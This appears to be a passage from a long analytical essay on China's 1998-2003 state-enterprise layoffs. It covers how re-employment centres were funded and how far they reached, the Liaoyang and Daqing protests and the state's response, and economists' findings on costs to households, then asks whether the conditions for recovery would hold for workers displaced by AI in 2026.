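The 73.1 billion yuan was only part of the money. Local government budgets, enterprises and social insurance (mainly the unemployment fund) were each supposed to provide a third of the centres' funding. But a city with many failing SOEs had the most laid-off workers, while its firms could not pay, its tax revenue was poor, and its insurance fund depended on contributions from the same firms. Ge admitted that all three sources often fell short, and that some workers received no allowance even after what he called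 the "powerful political mobilization of 1998".

By 1998 the funding had moved far from the formula of thirds, which assigned no share to the central government. The government reported that 15.9 billion yuan was raised that year for laid-off workers' living costs. In the breakdown Solinger reproduces, 47.4 percent came from the central government, 24.5 percent from local budgets and 14 percent from "society", which meant the unemployment fund, charities and mass organisations. The remaining 14 percent or so presumably came from the enterprises themselves.

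If the central share was 47.4 percent in all six years, total spending was about 154 billion yuan, or roughly 5,500 yuan per worker. This is only a guess, since the shares probably changed as the insurance fund grew, but it gives a better sense of the scale than the central share of 2,600 yuan does.

Even the larger figure leaves out dibao, severance pay, tax exemptions, the discounts local governments gave when selling firms, and unemployment insurance benefits for people who had finished their time in the centres. Total spending from the unemployment fund reached 20 billion yuan in 2003 alone. Pensions were a far bigger expense. That year the central government put 47.4 billion yuan into basic pension funds, almost two-thirds of what it had set aside for laid-off workers in six years. Most of this went to ordinary retirees. But because so many workers took early retirement, some of the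 cost of the layoffs must be in the pension accounts, and nobody has a good way to separate it.

### Who received help

The centres were a success by the government's account. According to the State Council Information Office's white paper on social security, some 24 million laid-off SOE workers registered with them from 1998 to 2003, all received their allowances in full and on time, and nearly 19 million, or 79 percent, found new jobs. The labour minister had earlier given a lower rate, saying in Xinhua's *17 million former SOE employees get jobs in China* (2002) that 17 million of 26 million laid-off workers had found work by June 2002 and that 90 percent had received help from a centre.

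Surveys and local records give a very different picture.

| People covered | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOE workers laid off since 1998 | June 2002 | 90% had received help from a centre | Xinhua |
| Officially recognised laid-off workers | End of 1999 | 90% were receiving an allowance | Official figure cited by Solinger |
| Laid-off workers in a national study of SOEs | 1997 | As many as half received no allowance | Solinger |
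| Nearly 2,500 workers in ten cities in Hubei | Late 1990s | 36% were receiving an allowance | Solinger |
| 400,000 surplus, laid-off and idle workers in Wuhan | September 2000 | 19% had a place in a centre | Solinger |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in date. The 1997 study predates the three guarantees, so it describes the problem Beijing was trying to fix but cannot show whether the fix worked. The Wuhan figure is better evidence because the centres had been running for more than two years by then. It also covers a wider group, including people at factories that had stopped production. The official percentage could be accurate and still misleading, because firms that could not afford the allowance avoided classing their workers as laid off, which excluded many of the people least likely to be paid.

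The claim that everyone received full payment on time is not credible. Ge, who worked within the government's own research system, described the opposite in 1999. Solinger met about 50 laid-off workers on Wuhan's streets, and hardly any were getting the full amount, although street vendors are likely to be worse off than most. The five-city survey in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, which did not rely on street encounters, also found that public assistance had limited coverage.

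"Re-employed" was also a broad category. Ge estimated that about 40 percent of the 16 million laid-off workers had found some kind of work, including undeclared jobs, by the end of 1998. Most of them were self-employed or had work from their old firm, and the majority had unstable or temporary jobs. A Wuhan woman Solinger interviewed washed dishes 12 hours a day for 300 yuan a month, only 20 yuan more than the centre allowance. China Labour Bulletin reports that the rate of re-employment through official channels had fallen to 30 percent by 2003, which is compatible with the cumulative 79 percent if the most employable workers had already left the centres.

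What laid-off workers received depended heavily on where they lived. Workers in Shanghai were more likely than those in inland cities to get both an allowance and a new job. Using official data for 1997, Hurst found that provinces with higher layoff rates tended to have lower rates of entry into the centres, as one would expect from funding in thirds. Central money must have narrowed the gap after 1998, but Wuhan's 19 percent suggests that much of it remained.

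Zhu seems to have known that aid was not reaching everyone. On a New Year visit to Hubei, where there had been labour unrest, he told officials to use "a thousand ways and means" to keep the unemployed from going hungry, according to the South China Morning Post's *Help jobless cope, urges Zhu*. He also told them to pay pensions promptly, but repeated that SOEs would have to lay off some workers.

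### The end of the centres

The centres were always meant to be temporary, and in mid-2000 the government announced it would stop setting up new ones. From 2001, people who lost SOE jobs were supposed to go straight to unemployment insurance, and firms ended these workers' contracts outright. The first large group of workers, which had entered the centres in 1998, reached the three-year limit at about the same time.

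Solinger was unsure whether officials closed the centres because they believed the programme was succeeding or because they had given up on it. A more ordinary explanation is that the centres had been a stopgap while the government built an insurance system that did not depend on the old employer. By 2001 that system had a surplus and more than 100 million members, but it was far from complete. Labour ministry officials had told Solinger in 1998 that they did not expect to provide cover outside the firm for all workers before 2020.

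At the end of 2003, 4.15 million people were receiving unemployment insurance, about half of the eight million registered as unemployed. The others had used up their benefits or had never qualified, so their support depended on dibao, the minimum living allowance, and on how much their city would pay.

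## Fieldwork and protest records: how unrest was contained

Many of the workers whom the aid programmes missed protested. The number of "mass incidents", the official term for protests, riots and similar gatherings, rose from about 8,700 in 1993 to 32,000 in 1999 and more than 58,000 in 2003, according to *Empowering the Police* (Wang 2014). These totals also include land and other disputes. The government does not publish local figures, so nobody can say how many incidents the layoffs caused.

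Interviews, leaflets and petitions give a better idea of what laid-off workers wanted. Most protests before 2002 involved the workers of one firm, lasted a few days at most and were about money. In July 2001, for example, coal workers in Jilin province blocked a railway for three days. The local government paid them a month of the wages they were owed and gave laid-off workers overdue stipends, and nobody reported any arrests. A collection of 156 labour protests from 2004 to 2007 includes 58 connected with SOEs, and in 39 the workers demanded better compensation for restructuring. Most of the laid-off workers whose protests were recorded wanted the state to meet its welfare obligations and did not ask for their old jobs back.

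SOE workers had some advantages as protesters. The political scientist Yongshun Cai points out that they had worked together, lived in the same factory neighbourhoods and sent their children to the same factory schools. They could also remind officials that the state had promised to look after them for life. A graduate who can't find a job because AI does the work would have no workmates to protest with and no such promise to cite.

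### How officials ended a protest

Most protesters blamed their managers and city leaders rather than the Party as a whole, and Beijing had reasons to leave it that way. Since 1991 it had held local officials responsible for public order through targets "with veto power". Missing one could cancel out an official's good results in everything else (Wang and Minzner 2015, *The Rise of the Chinese Security State*). Local leaders therefore wanted to end protests quickly, and Beijing could punish the ones who had caused them.

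Workers still weren't free to expose corrupt officials. Zhou Wei, a former Party member, accused the mayor of Shenyang of involvement in a pyramid scheme in 1999 and was sent to a labour camp for two years. Investigators later found gold bars worth US$6 million in the walls of the mayor's country houses, as Human Rights Watch's *Paying the Price* (2002) recounts.

Officials often paid protesters to go home. Hurst found that the worst-hit regions, such as the north-east, tended to rely on force, while richer ones could afford one-off payments. But even officials in poor cities paid protesters a little. In March 2002 as many as 10,000 laid-off miners and factory workers blocked the railway and the main road into Fushun, a coal city in the north-east. Officials gave each protester 75 yuan, about a quarter of the monthly allowance at Wuhan's re-employment centres, and sent in the People's Armed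 Police, a paramilitary force, to remove those who stayed.

Organisers fared worse, because police often arrested them after the crowd had gone. Workers learned to call them "representatives" instead of leaders. "We're just volunteers," one employee of a textile mill in Jiangsu told a reporter, adding that organisers on different shifts didn't know one another. Anyone planning a legal demonstration had to apply in person and give the police a name and address. The only legal trade union was the official federation, which answered to the Party, so workers broke the rules just by setting up their own.

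Officials also told laid-off workers to rely on themselves. Newspapers urged them to "liberate their thinking", and city officials in Liaoyang suggested that the unemployed look for work elsewhere. Many former oil workers in Daqing took the government's advice and put their severance money into small businesses, which quickly failed.

### Liaoyang

In the spring of 2002, Liaoyang and Daqing had the largest and longest workers' protests since 1989. The protests in Liaoyang, an industrial city in Liaoning province, began at the Ferroalloy Factory, which had once employed about 12,000 people. Its managers stopped paying into the pension and medical funds in 1995, leaving them 27 million yuan short by 2000, according to China Labour Bulletin's *The Liaoyang Protest Movement of 2002-03* (2003). By March 2002 the factory owed some staff two years' wages. Workers accused the director, Fan Yicheng,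 of looting the factory with the help of Gong Shangwu, a former mayor.

They had first tried official channels, petitioning the courts, the labour ministry and the Party's Central Committee from 1998, with little result. In May 2000 they blocked the highway to Shenyang, and police injured as many as 50 of them while breaking up the protest. In October 2001 the managers held the workers' vote required for bankruptcy. Two plainclothes police officers watched each of the 13 groups of voters, ballots against the bankruptcy plan were reportedly torn up, and the plan passed.

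On 11 March 2002 Gong told a television reporter that Liaoyang had no unemployed people. Human Rights Watch calculated from official statistics that 27 percent of the city's workers were laid off. About 17,000 people marched that day and the next, by participants' estimates, most of them from other struggling factories. They demanded their unpaid wages and pensions, an investigation of the bankruptcy and Gong's resignation. In a respectful, even affectionate, open letter, the Ferroalloy workers asked Jiang Zemin for help against local officials.

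City leaders met the workers' representatives on 12 March. They promised that nobody would be arrested and said they had set aside 4.4 million yuan for back pay, or only about 730 yuan for each of the roughly 6,000 people on the payroll when the factory went bankrupt. The workers called off the protests. Five days later, plainclothes men seized Yao Fuxin, one of the main organisers, when he went out to buy tobacco.

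The arrest made the protests bigger. Participants said some 4,000 Ferroalloy workers marched on 18 March, joined by as many as 30,000 people from about 20 other factories. On 20 March police and paramilitary troops seized three more representatives, Xiao Yunliang, Pang Qingxiang and Wang Zhaoming. Over the following months the city paid some of the overdue wages in instalments, reimbursed some medical bills and gave the poorest families cash or sacks of flour. It refused to release the four men, and workers kept demonstrating for them, sometimes by the thousands, until the end of the year.

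The accusations against the four kept changing. Police first held them for illegal demonstration. In June a spokesperson for the official trade union federation told a conference in Geneva that they had burned cars, and the government later accused them of "terrorism and sabotage". Han Dongfang, the director of China Labour Bulletin, telephoned officials in Liaoyang to ask about the accusations. The head of the city's official union said everything had been peaceful. A security official could recall only that Yao had led workers into the government canteen and that they took all the steamed bread. Han was hardly neutral, since prosecutors later named him a "hostile element", but the two officials had no obvious reason to lie in the workers' favour.

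Prosecutors dropped the charges against Pang and Wang and tried Yao and Xiao for subversion in January 2003. They cited the men's alleged membership of the banned China Democracy Party and their contacts with foreign reporters. Both denied joining the party, and Xiao asked how an unemployed worker could overthrow the government. The trial lasted four hours, and the prosecution called no witnesses. In May the court sentenced Yao to seven years in prison and Xiao to four. Fan, the factory director, had received 13 years in March for smuggling and for negligence that lost state property.

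### Daqing

Daqing, in Heilongjiang province, was a richer city and had once been held up as a model for Chinese industry. Some of its wells were drying up, and PetroChina, the parent of its oil company, had sold shares in Hong Kong and New York in April 2000. That November the oil company offered some 80,000 workers, more than a quarter of the oil workforce, severance payments of up to about 100,000 yuan. The company insisted that they had all signed voluntarily, but workers said they had been told to take the money or get nothing later.

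They were angry mainly because the company then changed the terms. The pension and medical premiums they had to pay rose by 46 percent in just over a year, and in February 2002 the company cancelled a heating subsidy worth 3,000 yuan a year. One woman who had opened a shop with her severance money told Human Rights Watch that the company had lied, but did not say she was poor.

About 3,000 former oil workers marched on the company's headquarters on 1 March in the name of an independent union committee. Three days later the crowd had grown to 50,000 by one count, though a participant put it at "well over 20,000". Protesters blocked a train bound for Russia for half an hour, hoping that foreign passengers would spread the news. Laid-off workers at oilfields in three other provinces also protested.

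The government sent in paramilitary troops and kept soldiers in trucks nearby. Police detained at least 60 people, and perhaps as many as 300, most of them briefly. The detainees included ten representatives who had entered the company building because officials seemed ready to negotiate. Police freed the ten after three days on condition that they stay away from the square where the crowds gathered. The company also withheld the March bonus from its current employees and blamed the protests, so some employees asked their former colleagues to stop protesting.

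By July 2002 nobody in Daqing had been formally charged. China Labour Bulletin says that inducements and concessions settled the dispute relatively quickly, perhaps because the workers had directed their demands at the company rather than the city government. But a reported 20,000 people were still outside the company's offices as late as mid-May.

### Why the crackdown was restrained

Human Rights Watch condemned the arrests and beatings but found the government's response "relatively restrained" compared with its campaigns against independent political parties and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in 1999. As many as 30,000 people had protested in Liaoyang, and only four faced formal charges. Beijing had reportedly told the north-eastern provinces to avoid force whenever possible.

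Part of the explanation was that attacking workers in public would have embarrassed the Party and undermined its claim to rule on behalf of the working class. Its leaders also knew that workers' movements had helped bring down governments in Poland and South Africa, and a harsh crackdown might have united workers who were still divided by firm and region. The government could also wait, because people who had already lost their jobs could not stop production.

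Fushun's miners had more leverage before they lost their jobs than after. In 1994, when a mine threatened to dismiss 20,000 of them, they slowed their work and sent petitions until the provincial government promised that nobody would lose a job. In 2002, when thousands had already been laid off, they got 75 yuan each. People displaced by AI would also have less leverage unless they protested before losing their work, as taxi drivers in Wuhan did when they complained about robotaxis.

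This restraint did not always extend to organisers. In May 2002, two men in Sichuan were sentenced to ten and eleven years for helping steel workers win back wages. Human Rights Watch published its assessment before Yao and Xiao were charged with subversion. The assessment describes the treatment of the crowds well but is less accurate about the people who organised them.

### Police chiefs and police budgets

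China's system of "stability maintenance", or *weiwen*, the Party's term for preventing and containing protest, was about seven years old when the main phase of layoffs began. Wang and Minzner traced the careers of the officials who ran the police and courts from 1978 to 2013 and compared them with Party documents. They date the turning point to early 1991, when leaders were reacting to the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe. A directive that February introduced the stability targets and set up committees to coordinate the response to crime and unrest.

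In November 2003, the Central Committee ordered that police chiefs in provinces, cities and counties gradually be given senior Party or government posts, citing the rise in mass incidents as one reason. More than half of provincial police chiefs already sat on their province's leadership team, and by 2012 over 90 percent did.

Wang tested whether this promotion brought the police more money, using data on 14 provinces from 1995 to 2006. The analysis compared the police share of each province's budget with the chief's rank a year earlier, controlling for the previous year's share, the province's wealth, its number of court cases and other differences. A seat on the leadership team was associated with an extra 0.22 percentage points of the budget for the police, whose average share was 4.3 percent. In Beijing in 2006, an extra 0.22 points would have been about 259 million yuan. Because each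 year's budget builds on the last, the effect would grow to nearly 0.6 points if the chief kept the seat for many years.

The estimate falls to 0.15 points, and becomes less certain, after adjusting for national changes from year to year. It might also arise because provinces worried about unrest both promoted their police chiefs and raised police budgets. Police budgets were also larger where fewer people worked for the state, perhaps because SOEs had helped to keep workers under control, or because the people they dismissed were now protesting. But that link is no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

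More money for the police does not necessarily mean more control. Greitens (2017), in *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity*, examined domestic security spending from 1992 to 2012 and found that it was not growing as a share of national expenditure, even though threats were growing. Some of the places that struggled most to pay for security were also likely to face acute threats. Greitens adds that giving police chiefs a better political position does not in itself make them better at managing society. These points are a fair objection to treating Wang's figures as a measure of the Party's strength, but the figures are still useful evidence of what its leaders worried about.

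### Welfare and state jobs as concessions

Fear of protest also seems to have affected welfare policy. As premier, Zhu Rongji argued that only a proper social security system could protect the country from shocks to its stability, and complained that many local governments were not collecting contributions from private and foreign firms. In the mid-2000s, large private and other non-state industrial firms in the median county still paid about 5 percent of wages into the pension, medical and unemployment funds, against a national guideline of 28 percent.

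Counties that had lost more SOE jobs between 1998 and 2003 collected more in insurance contributions from firms. Because counties with many layoffs may differ from others in ways that also affect what firms pay, a better test uses SOEs founded between 1964 and 1972, when the government scattered factories across the country for fear of war. Many later failed because they were in poor locations for business, which had little to do with how a county ran its insurance funds in 2005. By this method, the layoffs in the median county raised the contribution rate of non-state firms by about 2.4 percentage points, nearly half of the rate they paid. Counties where SOE workers had protested also collected more the following year.

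The cost of appeasing laid-off workers thus fell partly on private firms and their employees. But the figures begin in 2004, after the worst of the layoffs, and they measure money collected rather than what laid-off workers received. Counties with many failed SOEs also had many early retirees, so they might have needed the contributions even if nobody had threatened to protest.

The state could also give jobs to people who might otherwise cause trouble. Wen (2022), in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China*, studied this using household survey data from 2002 to 2009 and records of unrest in Xinjiang, the western region where some Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were in conflict with the government. After a violent year in Xinjiang, state firms in counties outside the region hired more minority men, especially where more Uyghurs lived, while private firms hired fewer.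 The pattern was what one would expect if the government were paying 26 percent of these men's wages.

Ethnic conflict provides only indirect evidence of how Beijing would treat people who lost their jobs to AI. Wen found more relevant evidence in floods and falls in export demand, after which state firms hired workers while private firms cut them. SOE employment stopped falling in about 2006 and stayed near 65 million, roughly a fifth of the urban workforce. Layoffs at state firms had caused unrest in the 1990s, but Wen thinks the government later kept these firms, despite their low productivity, partly because they helped to prevent it.

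### What the Party's survival proves

The Party survived these layoffs, which is some evidence that it is strong enough to survive another round, but less than it may seem. Suppose its chance of staying in power had been 95 percent if it was very secure and 70 percent if it was rather fragile. Survival would have been likely either way, so the Party's survival would favour the "very secure" hypothesis by a ratio of only 1.36 to 1.

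Survivorship bias, or drawing lessons only from the governments that survived, is also a problem. There are very few cases for judging how dangerous mass layoffs are to one-party states, and the best known is China, which dismissed tens of millions of workers without the government falling. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell before they could try anything similar, so their collapse doesn't show how often such a policy would fail.

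The leaders acted as though they might fail. They put security forces on high alert, paid protesters, and tried to keep workers in different cities from joining forces. In 1999, Jiang had told officials to match reform to what society could tolerate. The leaders may have overestimated the danger because they had recently watched other communist parties lose power. But they also had police reports that outsiders have never seen, so their fear is some evidence that the danger was real.

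China's leaders went ahead with SOE reform despite the protests. In June 2002, three months after the marches in Liaoyang, Vice-Premier Wu Bangguo said that the reform, including bankruptcy for unprofitable plants, was still vital. This is some evidence that leaders frightened by unrest would still accept large job losses. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for an ordinary economic gain, since China had just joined the World Trade Organization and its weaker SOEs were about to face more foreign competition.

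### How officials remember the layoffs

Chinese newspapers gave readers little chance to learn from the protests. The *Workers' Daily* regularly covered unpaid wages and bad severance deals in quieter times, but Human Rights Watch found no mention of the unrest when it searched the paper's website for the period from mid-March to the end of May 2002. Local reports of Fan Yicheng's trial described his crimes without saying that thousands of his former employees had been demonstrating for a year.

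The records officials made public were much more cheerful. The 2004 white paper on social security, for example, gave a glowing account of the re-employment centres. An official who knew the layoffs mainly from such documents could easily share the relaxed attitude to job losses that Sheehan described. Yet Yao Fuxin was still in prison when the white paper came out, and less than a year earlier the Central Committee's order on police chiefs had described keeping the country stable as a "daunting task".

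## Economic studies: who bore the cost, and whether the conditions of recovery still hold

An official can be relaxed about job losses if they make the economy more productive and the people affected soon find other work. Economists have tested both conditions against data on the 1990s layoffs and found that each was only partly met.

China grew very fast after the layoffs, but little of that growth came from closing state firms. *Grasp the Large, Let Go of the Small* (Hsieh and Song, 2015) uses the government's annual survey of industry, which covers every state-owned firm and all other firms above a minimum size. By 2007, more than 80 percent of the firms that were state-owned in 1998 had closed or been privatised. Those that closed had employed about 15 million people. Using a model of how firms compete for workers and capital, Hsieh and Song estimated that closures and privatisation accounted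 for about 3 percent of industrial growth from 1998 to 2007. Reorganising the surviving state firms and founding new ones accounted for another 21 percent. Most of the rest came from the growth of private firms.

The surviving state firms cut staff too. Hsieh and Song put the cut at about 40 percent, though their own employment counts (12.7 million in 1998 and 9.3 million in 2007) imply about 27 percent. These firms' productivity, allowing for both labour and capital, rose by 36 percent relative to private firms. To see how much of this gain came from shedding idle workers, Hsieh and Song made the extreme assumption that surplus staff explained the whole gap in output per worker. That still left a gain of 26 percent, so even then the cuts explained less than a third of the original 36 percent.

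The model takes each industry's labour force as fixed, so it leaves out any output lost while dismissed workers were idle. It may also miss an indirect benefit of the layoffs. *Reluctant Entrepreneurs* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tracks more than five million firms founded between 1993 and 2005. After 1998, provinces with heavier layoffs gained more new firms, and the average profits of those firms rose more than elsewhere. The difference lasted over ten years. Fang and colleagues think many able people had stayed in state jobs for the security and benefits, and started companies only when they had to leave. Hsieh and Song would have counted the success of those companies as private growth.

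But Fang and colleagues left out the self-employed, so their results don't apply to a former mill worker selling vegetables. Founders who started their careers before 1991 also did worse than younger ones.

### What households lost

Poorer workers bore most of the cost. *Liberalization to Inequality* (Xu and Zuo, 2023) uses household surveys from 1992 to 2004 to compare places that had depended heavily on state and collective employers with places that had not. It estimates that a place with an average share of SOE jobs lost 5.3 percentage points more employment than a place with none would have. The loss of income was more than twice as large for people near the bottom of the income scale as for those in the top 40 percent. By a rough calculation, the reform explains about 40 percent of the rise in urban income inequality in those years. The 5.3-point estimate is an extrapolation, because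 every city had some state employers, but the finding that the poor lost most does not depend on it.

Employees of urban collectives got less help than SOE workers, although their jobs disappeared faster. Between 1996 and 2002, employment fell by 64 percent in collectives and by 41 percent in SOEs. According to Xu and Zuo, people leaving SOEs received more severance pay and more support in finding work because the government relied more on SOEs to keep society stable. If help depended on closeness to the state, employees of private firms could expect even less, unless officials thought those employees were likely to cause trouble.

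Only about 30 percent of people who had been forced out of their jobs found new ones within a year, compared with about 62 percent of those who had left by choice. These figures come from the five-city survey by Giles, Park and Cai, as quoted by Fu, Zhu and Cheng in *Gender Difference in Intergenerational Effects of Laid-off Parents*.

The losses also affected workers' parents and children. Yifei Yang's *Urban–rural social security, adult children's layoffs and older parents' health* (2025) uses a health survey that followed the same households from 1991 to 2006. A layoff cut household income by about a third and raised the chance of illness for an older parent in the household by 4.8 percentage points, from a base of roughly 15 percent. The increase was 14 points for parents who lived in cities but had rural registration, and so had little access to pensions or health insurance. Yang found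 no clear effect on parents with urban registration and concludes that social security protected them. That is plausible, but the rural-registered group was small, and the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

Fu and colleagues found that girls whose fathers lost state jobs got less schooling and were more likely to end up in manual work, though they earned no less as adults. Boys' schooling did not suffer. Kong, Osberg and Zhou (2019), in *The Shattered "Iron Rice Bowl"*, found that the reform made boys heavier, by 1.8 kilograms for a typical ten-year-old, and had no significant effect on girls. Boys gained weight even when their parents kept their jobs, which they attributed to anxiety at home. Researchers who test many outcomes separately for sons and daughters will find some differences by chance, so these results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

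The most serious finding comes from *The Long-Term Effect of Job Loss on Mortality* (Song and Lim, 2020), a conference abstract on 3,494 SOE workers followed for about two decades. Those who lost their jobs had a 50 percent higher risk of dying at any given time, and the risk was highest for people who had lost their jobs in their thirties. Song and Lim regard the link as causal because policy drove the layoffs. But managers chose whom to dismiss, and they may have started with workers who were already unwell.

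Workers who kept their jobs also saved more, for fear of losing them. In *Breaking the "Iron Rice Bowl"*, He, Huang and colleagues (2014) used surveys from 1995 and 2002 to compare the savings of SOE households with those of government employees, whose jobs were still safe. Cautious people tend to choose secure jobs, which would distort the comparison, so the study included only people whom officials had assigned to their posts. He, Huang and colleagues estimate that fear of losing income accounted for about 40 percent of the financial wealth that SOE households built up between the surveys. Women, less educated workers and employees of locally owned SOEs, who were all more likely to be laid off, saved more out of caution. The true figure could be higher, because Zhu Rongji's plan to halve the civil service may have frightened government employees into saving more too.

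### Places that fell behind

Some cities suffered economically for years after the layoffs. In *Business Environment after SOE Reforms*, Xu and Xu found that each extra percentage point of a city's peak unemployment rate in the 1990s was associated with 11.5 percent fewer foreign firms and 19.6 percent less foreign capital five years later. They suggest this was because cities with many unemployed people spent less on schools, hospitals and other services, and because their residents became more hostile to Western countries. State firms came to play a larger role in these cities.

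The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The percentages imply an average of about nine foreign firms per city, but the census that Xu and Xu used counted roughly 78,000 nationwide, so their measure must be narrower than the total. Foreign investors also had other reasons to avoid remote cities with old factories, and the statistical controls may not capture them all.

The north-east never regained its old position. In Tiexi, an industrial district of Shenyang, 80 percent of the companies that had made it famous had stopped production by the late 1990s, and half of its 300,000 industrial workers had lost their jobs, according to Asterisk. Since 2000, more people have left the region than moved in. Its share of China's population fell from 8.66 percent in 1990 to 7.9 percent in 2016. The region also contained half of the 68 Chinese cities whose populations were still shrinking in the 2010s.

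The layoffs only partly caused the northeast's decline. The region's birth rate has been below the national average for more than three decades, and some of its cities were losing people before the main phase of layoffs began. Investment and young workers were also moving to the south coast. The population of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew from 20 million to 43 million between 1991 and 2001. National growth did much more for people who could move there than for older factory workers in cities like Shenyang who could not sell their flats.

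### What absorbed the workers after 2002

Urban unemployment stopped rising around 2002, and Feng and colleagues give two main reasons. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports grew from $266 billion that year to $2.2 trillion in 2013, which created factory jobs. The first students from the university expansion also began to graduate in 2002, better qualified than earlier school-leavers.

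Private firms did most of the hiring. By Hsieh and Song's counts, private industrial firms founded after 1998 employed 30.8 million people in 2007, about twice as many as had worked in the state firms that closed. Housing also added to demand. Work units stopped allocating flats in the late 1990s, so families began to buy them, and builders put up new districts around most large cities.

But the new jobs often went to people who had not been laid off. The number of migrant workers in cities rose from 39 million in 1997 to 145 million in 2009, and employers preferred young migrants or new graduates to laid-off workers in their forties and fifties. Some laid-off workers left the official count of the jobless by reaching retirement age. A woman who lost her factory job at 45 in 1998 reached the normal retirement age of 50 in 2003.

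China's experience weakens the idea that displaced workers will recover as long as the economy grows. Growth reached 14.2 percent in 2007, but by Feng and colleagues' original estimate, unemployment among registered urban residents still averaged 10.9 percent from 2002 to 2009. Fast growth kept the losses from getting worse but did not return most of the older workers to anything like their former jobs.

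### The same conditions in 2026

The economy is now growing at about half the rate of the mid-2000s or less. It grew by 4.6 percent in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Foreign trade is still strong, with combined imports and exports of goods up 18.8 percent. AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026) attributes this year's growth to an export boom driven by AI, which looks likely to protect the economy into 2027. Leaders therefore have an economic reason to keep promoting the technology even if it eliminates jobs at home.

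Demand inside China is much weaker. Retail sales in October were only 0.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to People's Daily Online's *China's economy remains broadly stable in October* (2026). In the first ten months of the year, property investment fell by 21.6 percent and total fixed investment by 8.1 percent, according to Trend's *China* (2026), an Austrian news report.

| Condition | During the recovery from the layoffs | 2024–2026 |
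|---|---|---|
| Growth | 14.2% at its peak in 2007 | 4.6% in the first three quarters of 2026 |
| Foreign trade | Exports up about eightfold, 2001–2013 | Goods trade up 18.8% in the first three quarters of 2026 |
| Property | New private housing market, construction boom | Investment down 21.6%, January to October 2026 |
| Higher education | Yearly intake up from 1.1 million in 1998 to 5.5 million in 2006 | About 12.2 million graduates in 2025 |
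| Working-age population | Growing | Down by almost 7 million in 2024 |
| Public finances | Revenue at 11% of GDP in 1996, then rising | Revenue at about 16% of GDP in 2024, but heavy local debt |
| Main urban employer | The state, with about 60% of workers in 1995 | Private firms and self-employment |

Public finances are the hardest of these to judge. Government revenue had fallen from 36 percent of GDP in 1978 to 11 percent in 1996, according to Xu and Xu, so Zhu Rongji had little money to spend on laid-off workers. Beijing could afford more today. But cities and counties would have to deliver much of the help, and many of them are deep in debt. In late 2024 the central government approved a 10 trillion yuan programme to refinance debts that local governments had kept off their books. The property slump has also cut local governments' income from land sales. As in the 1990s, the places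 with the most unemployed people could be the least able to support them.

Unemployment is also starting from a slightly higher level than in the 1990s. The official survey rate, which includes migrants, averaged 5.2 percent in the first three quarters of 2026. The nearest equivalent from before most of the layoffs is Giles, Park and Zhang's estimate of 4.0 percent for January 1996, though their method was different.

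### Different workers and a different employer

The typical laid-off worker of 1998 was over 35, had left school early and worked in a state factory. The people most exposed to AI include new graduates, office staff, programmers and drivers, and most of them work for private firms or for themselves.

Graduates were among the safest groups in the 1990s, and sending more young people to university was one way to ease the pressure on jobs. That would work less well if AI did the jobs that degrees lead to. Youth unemployment is already close to 17 percent, according to Asterisk, which says this is partly because the university expansion produced more graduates than there were suitable jobs. More postgraduate places could still keep some young people out of the job market for two or three years, but employers would have even better AI by the time they graduated.

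The best historical comparison for today's graduates may be the young people who were looking for their first jobs during the layoffs. Among people without a high-school diploma, Xu and Zuo found that the reform reduced employment more than three times as much for those under 25 as for those over 40. Feng and colleagues found that women born in the 1970s had an unemployment rate of about 10 percent at around age 30, compared with 3 percent for women born in the 1960s. The gap had closed by age 40, so the effects of a bad start lasted perhaps ten years or more. Graduates shut out by AI might recover more slowly, because the layoffs eventually ended and AI will probably keep improving.

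Drivers could be in a different position, since many are migrants from the countryside. *The Costs of Worker Displacement in Urban Labor Markets of China* (2013), a discussion paper based on a 2009 survey, reports that migrants who lost their jobs did not have longer spells of unemployment or lose wages, while displaced urban residents had much longer spells of unemployment and large wage losses. Migrants had fewer privileges to lose and could take other casual work. But robotaxis and delivery robots could reduce several kinds of casual work at once, leaving displaced drivers with fewer alternatives.

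In the 1990s officials could control the pace and terms of layoffs because the state owned the firms. They have no such direct control over private software companies. They can make dismissals more expensive, pressure managers, subsidise hiring or restrict particular uses of AI. But it is harder to make a firm recruit people it does not need, especially if nobody notices that it has stopped recruiting.

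The state still has more direct influence than company registers show. Of the industrial firms that Hsieh and Song identified as state-controlled in 2012, almost 60 percent were not registered as state-owned. Many were limited companies in which a state conglomerate held the controlling share. Beijing could order such firms to keep staff or hire graduates, but they could not absorb everyone, because the private sector supplies more than 80 percent of urban jobs by the usual official estimate.

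Private ownership also reduces what the state owes workers. SOE workers could accuse the government of breaking its side of a bargain. A dismissed programmer can claim only severance pay and unemployment insurance, and a graduate who was never hired can claim neither. Officials might find it easier to let private employers cut jobs, because those employers would get some of the blame. But people who were told that study and hard work would bring a good job may feel that they had a bargain with the state too, even if it was never written down.

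### Whether an ageing workforce helps

The strongest reason for optimism is that China's working-age population is shrinking, whereas the labour force was still growing when SOEs were laying off workers. The number of people aged 16 to 59 fell by almost seven million in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics, and people aged 60 and over made up 22 percent of the population by the end of that year. If machines take over the work of people who retire, a country can automate a great deal without laying anyone off. Chinese manufacturers seem to be preparing for this, as output of industrial robots rose by 29.1 percent in the first three quarters of 2026.

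China's working-age population is shrinking by about seven million people, or 0.8 percent, a year. If AI and robots removed 0.8 percent of jobs each year, the number of jobs per working-age person would stay about the same. The layoffs of 1998 to 2003 took nearly 2 percent of urban jobs a year, so ageing at the present rate would offset a little under half of another shock of that size. Since 2025 the government has been raising the retirement age in small steps, which will relieve the pension funds but keep older people in the job market for longer.

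The calculation doesn't account for differences between workers. Many of the people now retiring worked on farms, building sites and production lines, while AI is more likely to replace junior accountants and customer-service staff. A law graduate is unlikely to apply for a retiring welder's job, and might not be hired if they did. The government also can't use early retirement for young workers, as it did for many SOE workers in their forties and fifties.

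Weak demand could make the losses harder to absorb, whatever the age of the workforce. If office workers react to AI as SOE families reacted to the layoffs, even those who keep their jobs will spend less and save more. Shops and restaurants would then need fewer staff, just when services are the obvious place for displaced people to look for work. In the early 2000s, exports and construction made up for weak household spending. Exports could do so again, but construction is shrinking, and other countries may not keep buying so much more from China every year.

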